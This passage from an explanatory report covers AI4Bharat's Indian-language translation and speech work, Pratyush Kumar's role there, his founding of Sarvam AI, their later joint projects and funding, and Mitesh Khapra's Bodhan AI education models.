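Gala and colleagues mainly used chrF++, which counts the short runs of characters and words that a machine translation shares with a human one. It suits Indian languages better than BLEU because it gives credit for a word with the right stem and the wrong ending. The table shows IndicTrans2's average lead in points, over the languages that both systems supported:

| Test | Direction | Lead over Google | Lead over Microsoft | Lead over NLLB |
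|---|---|---|---|---|
| IN22, written text | From English | 4.2 | 1.7 | 4.1 |
| IN22, written text | Into English | 1.1 | 4.2 | 0.7 |
| IN22, conversation | From English | 2.8 | 1.5 | 3.9 |
| IN22, conversation | Into English | 0.1 | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| FLORES | From English | 0.3 | 0.2 | 2.3 |
| FLORES | Into English | −0.5 | 3.5 | 0.1 |

IndicTrans2 had its largest lead over each rival on IN22, the lab's own test. On FLORES, created by Meta's researchers, it was roughly level with Google in both directions and with Microsoft when translating from English. That was still a large improvement on 2021, when Google or Microsoft beat the first IndicTrans in every language on an earlier version of FLORES.

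The averages also don't show the model's most useful gains. It scored 57.8 on written text translated from English into Dogri, ten points more than Google, and it handled Bodo, which none of the three rivals covered. But it scored only 33.4 for Santali, and Gala and colleagues acknowledged that it generalized poorly to Santali, Manipuri in the Meitei script and Sindhi in Devanagari. Their human evaluation used only 100 sentences.

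Licensing was another difference. Meta had released NLLB for non-commercial use only, whereas AI4Bharat let companies build products with IndicTrans2.

These comparisons cover the systems of 2023, not those available in late 2026. The team followed the main model with a version about a fifth of its size, for cheaper computers, and another that translates between Indian languages without going through English. The hand translation also continued, and in 2024 AI4Bharat had more than 100 translators working towards 2.2 million sentence pairs, over three times the number of Wikipedia sentences in the IndicTrans2 data.

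### Kumar's documented duties

Gala and colleagues divided the work on IndicTrans2 into seven areas and named the main contributors to each. Pratyush Kumar appears in three:

| Area | Is Kumar listed? | Others listed |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting and mining sentence pairs | No | Three people |
| Human translation | Yes | Khapra, Kunchukuttan and four others |
| Model training | No | Four people |
| Distillation (making the smaller model) | No | Four people |
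| Model evaluation | No | Kunchukuttan and six others |
| Research leads | Yes | Dabre, Khapra and Kunchukuttan |
| Conceptualization and direction | Yes | Khapra, Kunchukuttan and Raghavan |

The names in each list are alphabetical, so Kumar's position does not indicate his rank. Aswanth Kumar, who worked on collecting sentence pairs, is a different person. A note on the title page places Pratyush Kumar's work at the Nilekani Centre, IIT Madras and Microsoft, but does not indicate how he split his time.

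Khapra appears in the same three areas, so the two founders had similar recorded roles on this project, as senior researchers who set the direction and left the training of the models to others. Human translation is the most practical of Kumar's three areas, but Gala and colleagues did not explain what he did there. He may have helped to design the process, write the guidelines or oversee the teams.

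Two of his other papers from the period show only that he worked on more than one kind of language technology. IIT Madras's Robert Bosch Centre lists both among his publications in RBCDSAI's *Pratyush Kumar*: *IndicMT Eval*, the lab's 2022 study of how to score translations, and a paper on speech recognition. *IndicVoices* has 21 authors. Kumar is second-last, and the only one whom Javed and colleagues did not list under any area of work. They credited Khapra alone with conceiving and directing the project. By the time the paper appeared, Kumar's affiliations were IIT Madras and Sarvam AI, although the fieldwork had begun while he was still at the centre.

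The evidence that Kumar helped direct research is good, but it comes from one large project, and he shared the role with three others. He probably supervised students, since he was a research lead and the IndicTrans2 team included two master's students at the centre, but Gala and colleagues did not name the students' supervisors. No available document credits him with raising money.

According to the documents, people other than Kumar handled daily management. Gala and colleagues thanked Karunganni and Venkateswaran for running the translation teams, and said the two lead authors, Jay Gala and Pranjal Chitale, had coordinated many of the project's activities. Khapra was responsible for the government's data work.

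## Kumar's move to Sarvam AI and the lab after 2023

Kumar and Raghavan founded Sarvam AI about a year after the Nilekani Centre opened. Kumar had been one of the centre's leaders and Raghavan its chief mentor. Sarvam AI dates its founding to August 2023, while Bera (2025) in the Financial Express put it in July. Khapra stayed at IIT Madras and continued to run the lab.

### Why they started a company

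In December 2023 the company announced that it had raised US$41 million from the venture capital firms Lightspeed, Peak XV and Khosla Ventures. Rai, in *Minuscule AI startup raises $41 million to tap growth in Indian market*, called it the largest funding round by an early-stage AI company in India. The amount raised was about nine times the Nilekanis' 2022 grant.

In the announcement, Kumar said he wanted Sarvam AI to attract "the brightest minds to tackle foundational research challenges right here in India". The founders chose the name, Sanskrit for "all", because they wanted to make AI accessible to everyone. Raghavan compared the opportunity to Aadhaar, where he had seen the value of building basic technology and deploying it to a whole population. He described a more commercial ambition in Business Today's *There's no reason we can't do these things in India* (March 2026), asking "can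 we build a truly large technology company out of India?"

Neither founder explained in these statements why they needed a company rather than a larger lab. They came closest in a December 2023 interview with Analytics India Magazine. Raghavan said hiring an expert team and paying for computing would take significant investment, which revenue from customers would justify. Kumar wanted application developers to use the models because more data from their users would help improve the models. The founders planned to open-source some of their work and keep other parts proprietary. They might sell subscriptions or custom models, but Raghavan said nothing was settled.

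### How the company used AI4Bharat's name

Sarvam AI cited Kumar's work at AI4Bharat as a credential from the start. The funding announcement described him as "a founder" of the lab with a record of building state-of-the-art models for Indian languages that were already in public and commercial use. The company later wrote on its website that he had "led the country's open-source AI efforts across Indian languages". That description is generous to Kumar, who directed the lab's work with Khapra and others.

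The lab also helped Kumar reach investors. Peak XV wrote in *Sarvam's Mission to Build a UPI for AI* (2023) that it had come across his work on AI4Bharat and been absorbed by his blog on spiritualism and AI. (UPI is India's instant-payment system.) The firm added that several of his best students had left well-paid jobs around the world to join Sarvam, but did not say whether they had worked at the lab. Outlook Business' *Changemakers 2024* quoted a Peak XV managing director saying the same about Kumar in almost identical words, so both articles rely on one investor's account.

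### Kumar's position at IIT Madras and in the lab

Kumar's full-time post at IIT Madras ended in 2021, although some accounts say he left in 2023 to start Sarvam. By the time the centre opened in July 2022, he was already an adjunct, usually a part-time role held alongside a main job elsewhere. NDTV reported in February 2026 that he "remains adjunct faculty", and Business Today's *The Sarvam Moment* also called him an adjunct in March. Founding Sarvam therefore does not seem to have changed his formal status at the institute. The job he gave up in 2023 was most likely at Microsoft Research, where NDTV reported that he had spent two years. An IIT Madras publications page lists him as an assistant professor, but its biography stops at his appointment in 2018.

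No available document gives the date when Kumar stopped leading AI4Bharat. In May 2023 he was one of the research leads on IndicTrans2. IndicVoices, which Javed and colleagues published in March 2024, lists Khapra under AI4Bharat and IIT Madras but Kumar only under IIT Madras and Sarvam. He probably stepped back between those two dates, although author affiliations are weak evidence of who manages a lab. AI4Bharat's website describes the lab as "Led by Prof. Mitesh M. Khapra", and Kunchukuttan calls himself a founding member and co-lead.

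Kumar kept his ties with the researchers. The publication database AMiner lists a paper from a 2025 conference on speech and signal processing that he wrote with Khapra and 11 others, several of whom had worked on IndicVoices. Papers can take a long time to appear, so this one may describe work from before he left.

### Models and data that passed between them

Sarvam released its first model, OpenHathi, in December 2023. The company adapted Llama 2, Meta's open model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), for Hindi. According to Analytics Vidhya's *Indian Startup Releases OpenHathi* (2023), the team trained the model in two stages. It first added Hindi vocabulary, represented initially by random numbers, and trained the model to align these representations with what it had already learned. It then trained the model on Hindi and English together so that it learned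 connections between words in the two languages. AI4Bharat supplied language resources and benchmarks.

In January 2024 AI4Bharat trained Sarvam AI's OpenHathi model further to follow instructions in Hindi and released the result as Airavata. This is the clearest case of the two organizations using each other's work.

The evidence for a partnership on IndicVoices is weaker. In November 2024 the government portal IndiaAI presented the speech dataset as a collaboration between IIT Madras, AI4Bharat and Sarvam. But Kumar is the only one of the paper's 21 authors who lists Sarvam as an affiliation, and the portal attributed the funding to the IT ministry, Nilekani Philanthropies and EkStep. The portal's writers may have mistaken one author's new job for a corporate partnership. By then the dataset had grown to 12,000 hours of speech from 22,563 people in 208 districts, with 3,200 hours transcribed.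 Its licence allows anyone to use it commercially, so Sarvam would not have needed a partnership to train on it.

In April 2025, the government chose Sarvam AI to build a "sovereign" large language model, one that India would develop and control itself. Kumar said the company would make three versions: a large one for reasoning, a small one for real-time use and a compact one for devices. He said Sarvam was collaborating with AI4Bharat to build them, but did not specify what the lab would do. In its March 2026 profile, Business Today attributed the finished models to 30 to 40 people at Sarvam and mentioned AI4Bharat only as part of Kumar's earlier career, so the lab's contribution remains unclear.

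In February 2026, Sarvam released two models, Sarvam-30B and Sarvam-105B, which it had trained on 4,096 Nvidia processors obtained through the government's IndiaAI Mission. Press Information Bureau's *Sarvam AI Powering a Made-in-India AI Revolution* (2026) puts the government's financial and computing support for the company at Rs 246.72 crore. Kumar argued that a country as important as India needed its own AI laboratory, but said the national goal should be to get AI to as many people as possible. In November 2026, critics asked whether a company with this support should sell access to Chinese models through its new Token Factory service. Kumar replied that the service ran on privately funded processors, and the IT ministry's top civil servant, S. Krishnan, said the government saw no misuse of its support.

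That dispute did not involve AI4Bharat. There seems to be no published criticism of Sarvam's origins in a lab funded by philanthropists and the government.

### Listen at Scale and VoicERA

EkStep, which had supported the lab since at least 2021, also brought it together with Sarvam in Listen at Scale, a 31-day programme that EkStep hosted in January and February 2026. Twenty government bodies and non-profits used AI systems to phone people in their own languages. Sarvam provided the technology, and AI4Bharat, the "knowledge partner", was responsible for studying the results. Each organization received 500,000 minutes of calls. Sarvam AI's *Listen at Scale* (2026) values all the minutes together at Rs 1 crore, which works out at one rupee a minute.

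The company reported that the calls totalled more than 7.4 million minutes and reached about 5 million people. In one campaign, the systems telephoned people with disabilities to ask what help they needed. More than 1.4 million calls produced about 51,000 profiles, including 45,000 requests for assistive devices. Sarvam reported "meaningful engagements" on 83 per cent of the connected calls, but a call had to last only 15 seconds to count. In another campaign, the National Health Authority called older people about free health cover, and average daily enrolment rose by 42 per cent within 30 days. Without a comparison group, it is hard to know how much of that increase the calls caused.

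VoicERA, which EkStep also supports, is open-source software for building telephone services of this kind. It manages the phone connection and combines speech recognition, a language model and a synthetic voice so a caller can hold a conversation. Organizations can choose which models and phone companies to use. EkStep Foundation lists AI4Bharat as a co-creator, and three of the lab's models are available for it: IndicConformer for speech recognition, IndicTrans3 for translation and IndicParler for synthetic speech. Bhashini hosts the system.

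The same EkStep page names Sarvam as the technology partner for Listen at Scale and includes it in a wider list of partners, alongside Intel, Nvidia and Anthropic, but does not list it as a co-creator of VoicERA. Digital India's *VoicERA Launched on BHASHINI National Infrastructure at India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) credits the launch to Bhashini and EkStep with three collaborators, including AI4Bharat but not Sarvam. VoicERA is therefore better evidence of the lab's continuing tie to EkStep than of joint work with Kumar's company. VoicERA also does much the same job as Samvaad, the Sarvam platform behind Listen at Scale.

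### The second Nilekani grant

In June 2025 Nandan Nilekani committed a second multi-year grant to AI4Bharat. EkStep announced the grant, and Entrepreneur India reported that it brought his total funding to Rs 70 crore. Some headlines, including the one on TICE News' *Building Bharat's AI Backbone*, made Rs 70 crore look like the size of the new grant, although the TICE article correctly gave it as the total.

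None of these reports gave the size of the new grant. Subtracting the Rs 36 crore that IIT Madras announced in 2022 from the total leaves Rs 34 crore, so the second grant was probably slightly smaller than the first. This estimate is uncertain because the total may also include money EkStep paid for work on Samanantar in 2021.

Inc42 reported that the new money would expand the lab's work on open-source language tools. Nilekani told Business Standard that AI4Bharat was building infrastructure to let every Indian use digital services in the language they speak. On its website, the lab also thanks Nvidia, Microsoft and Google for computing credits and research grants.

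### Public services that use the lab's models

By 2025 several public bodies were reportedly using AI4Bharat's models. Business Standard listed some of them when it covered the second grant, and AI4Bharat has published a list of its own. Together they name these uses:

| Service or public body | Reported use |
|---|---|
| Bhashini | Speech and translation for services in government, healthcare and finance |
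| Supreme Court of India | Translating judgments into regional languages through its SUVAS system |
| National Payments Corporation of India | Letting people make payments by voice |
| Kisan e-Mitra | Giving farmers information through a chatbot |
| Reserve Bank of India and land records | Searching for names across languages |

The last use relies on the lab's transliteration tools, which can match a name typed in Roman letters to a record in Tamil or Hindi.

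DT Next repeated the court and farming examples and added that the lab supplied about 80 per cent of the datasets in Bhashini. The figure is plausible because collecting data for Bhashini was the lab's formal job, but the newspaper did not say whether it was based on the number of datasets, sentences or hours of speech.

These reports are reasonable evidence that public bodies adopted the models, but much weaker evidence of how well the services work. Business Standard was covering a funder's announcement, and AI4Bharat was describing its own achievements. Neither reported how many people used each service or how often the models made mistakes, though one wrong word or number could matter a great deal in a court judgment or a payment.

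### Khapra and Bodhan AI

In 2025 TIME magazine put Khapra on its list of the 100 most influential people in AI. Free Press Journal's *Who Is Mitesh Khapra?* contrasted him with the heads of billion-dollar companies who filled much of the list. Khapra told TIME that technology for Indian languages lagged behind English because "we do not have enough datasets". He had made the same argument five years earlier in the lab's first language papers, before the lab sent people to record speech in hundreds of districts.

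Khapra's next large project was in education. He is the principal investigator of both AI4Bharat and Bodhan AI, a centre that IIT Madras incubated to develop AI for schools. On 4 September 2026, the two organizations released four models that recognize speech, generate speech, translate, and read printed or handwritten text. Speech recognition covers 27 Indian languages and text reading covers 23, according to Deccan Chronicle's *IIT Madras' CoE Rolls Out Four AI Models for Indian Languages* (2026). Developers can download and adapt the models or use them through an online service.

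For speech recognition, the team took Nemotron 3.5 ASR, an open model from Nvidia, and trained it further on Indian languages, dialects and accents. Free Press Journal's *Bodhan AI, IIT Madras & NVIDIA Launch Open AI Models* (2026), an agency report from a week after the release, describes the models as a collaboration with Nvidia. It includes no test results, so readers cannot use it to compare the models with the lab's earlier systems or with Sarvam's.

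Sarvam already offered its own speech recognition, synthetic voices, document reading and translation, so its products now overlapped with the lab's. Khapra told The Week that Bodhan AI aimed "to build with the ecosystem, not compete with it". He wanted a common set of models so that institutions would not have to duplicate work.

Bodhan AI also announced two applications based on the models. One is a tutor for pupils in Classes 6 to 12, who can ask questions by text or voice in 22 languages and get explanations drawn from their textbooks. The other helps teachers write lesson plans and worksheets and mark pupils' work, and teachers can edit or reject whatever it produces. Both will be free for pupils, teachers and participating state governments.
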